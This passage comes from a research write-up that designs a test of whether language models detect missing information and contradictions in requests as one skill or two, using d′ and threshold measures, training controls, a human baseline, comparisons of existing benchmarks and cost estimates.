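| 0.5 and 0.9 | Perfect | 13 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | Perfect | 81 |
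| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 75 |

In the last row, noise shrinks the two correlations to 0.32 and 0.58, which are much harder to tell apart, so the study needs nearly six times as many models. Adding tasks would usually take fewer resources than adding that many models.

Related models provide less information than independent ones. As a rough guide, if models come in families of three and half of the variation in scores is between families, a test that would need 81 independent models needs about 162. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, accounted for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their margins of error. A panel of that size could distinguish one skill from two loosely related ones, but probably not from two closely related ones.

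### Training in both directions

Training some copies of a model on requests with missing information and others on contradictory requests takes far fewer models than comparing how models rank on the two tasks. AskBench's paired versions came close to this design, but they used false claims instead of contradictions and included no problem-free requests in training.

Dong and colleagues' results show why a test must include clean requests, which have no gaps or contradictions. They trained four models to say "yes" more readily to questions about physical tools, but the models' discrimination did not change significantly. The models also became more willing to act on all six other benchmarks, including QuestBench, where a model decides whether it has enough information to answer. A tendency to ask can therefore spread between tasks that have little in common. If training on gaps makes a model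 point out more contradictions, that is weak evidence of a shared capability unless its discrimination for contradictions (d′) also rises.

Training the same models on correct answers raised their discrimination, but only on the kind of question they had practised. On the other benchmarks, discrimination rose in some cases and fell in others, and the changes were no larger than those from training on shuffled answers. A training study of faulty requests should include the same control by training a copy of the model on the same requests with shuffled labels. It should also repeat each kind of training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

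Suppose d′ starts at 1 for both missing information and contradictions, and training on either one raises its own d′ to 2. If training on missing information also raises d′ for contradictions to 1.8, most of what the model learned applies to both. If d′ for contradictions rises only to 1.1, very little does. The test also has to train on contradictions and measure d′ for missing information, because practice with contradictions might teach a model to check everything, while practice with missing prices might teach it only to look for prices.

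### A human baseline

People should take the test too. If they find 90% of the gaps and 60% of the contradictions, a model with the same rates has no special weakness with contradictions. Their answers would also reveal bad test cases, such as a "clean" request that several people question for a good reason. Unlike the people who checked VagueBench, the test-takers mustn't see the complete versions of the requests.

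*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) compares models with humans on a related problem, a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured grids and a listener has to pick it out. Human pairs succeeded 92% of the time, and GPT-5-mini succeeded 91% of the time without asking anything. When it was free to ask, GPT-5-mini did so in 13% of rounds, mostly sensibly, since it had been right in only 71% of those rounds when it couldn't ask. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, but about as often when the grids were easy to tell apart as when they were hard. The human figure covers only success, so even here it's unclear how often a person would have asked.

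### How existing tests compare

| Study | Gaps and contradictions in the same tasks | Clean requests | Model must find the planted fault | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somasekharan and colleagues | Separate cases | No | Yes | Dialogue |
| Wu and Fard | Yes, a few with both | One model, in a side experiment | No | Question or code |
| Larbi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only its type | Code and labelling |
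| *VCSearch* | Same sources | Yes | No | Rejection |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including mild faults | Only its type | Refusal with a reason |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gaps and false claims | Small separate set | Yes | Dialogue |
| Wan and colleagues | Partly, some with both | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Tao and colleagues | Gaps and false claims | Yes | Yes | Agent |
| Fang and colleagues | Gaps only | No score for needless questions | Yes | Dialogue and code |
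| Ta and colleagues | Ambiguity only | No | Yes | Dialogue |

EA-Bench, by Wan and colleagues, comes closest to a test that could tell the two apart. Its main shortcomings are that it is small (63 original tasks and nine models) and uses different tasks for different faults. Extending it would be quicker than building a new test.

Tao and colleagues' test is also useful because each search task is a chain of clear and faulty steps, and a question at a clear step counts as a false alarm. Agents often detected factual errors more easily than missing criteria, such as which ranking the user meant by "best". Tao and colleagues suggest this is because a factual error conflicts with the search results, while a missing criterion leaves several paths that look reasonable. However, their combined detection score depends on the mix of clear and faulty steps, so d′ for each type of fault would be more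 informative.

### Results that would support each hypothesis

| Result | One skill | Two skills | Shared skill, different tendencies to speak up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between d′ for gaps and d′ for contradictions, corrected for noise | Near 1 | Clearly below 1 | Near 1 |
| Thresholds for the two faults | Similar within each model | Could follow any pattern | Differ within models, in different directions |
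| Scores across the three formats | No grouping by skill | Group by skill in every format, including detection | Group by skill in dialogue and action, but not in detection |
| Training on one fault | Raises d′ for both | Raises d′ mainly for that fault | Raises d′ for both or neither, and lowers the threshold mainly for that fault |

The first row matters most because it distinguishes the two-skill explanation from both alternatives. The thresholds help to choose between those alternatives. Using both measures on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would show which explanation of the change of leader in SciConvBench is right.

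Intermediate results are likely. A corrected correlation of 0.8 would mean that the skills overlap heavily but not completely, and a developer would still need to test both. Researchers should decide in advance how far below 1 the correlation must be to indicate two skills, because otherwise they could interpret almost any result as support for the answer they prefer.

A full test of 200 tasks, each in four versions and three formats, on 81 models would produce 194,400 replies or dialogues. Having a model judge them all would cost roughly $5,000 at the rate Somasekharan and colleagues paid, about $151 for 5,710 dialogues. Running the models, especially as agents, would cost more. A pilot with 13 unrelated models would need about a sixth as many runs and could distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.5 if the scores were reliable enough.
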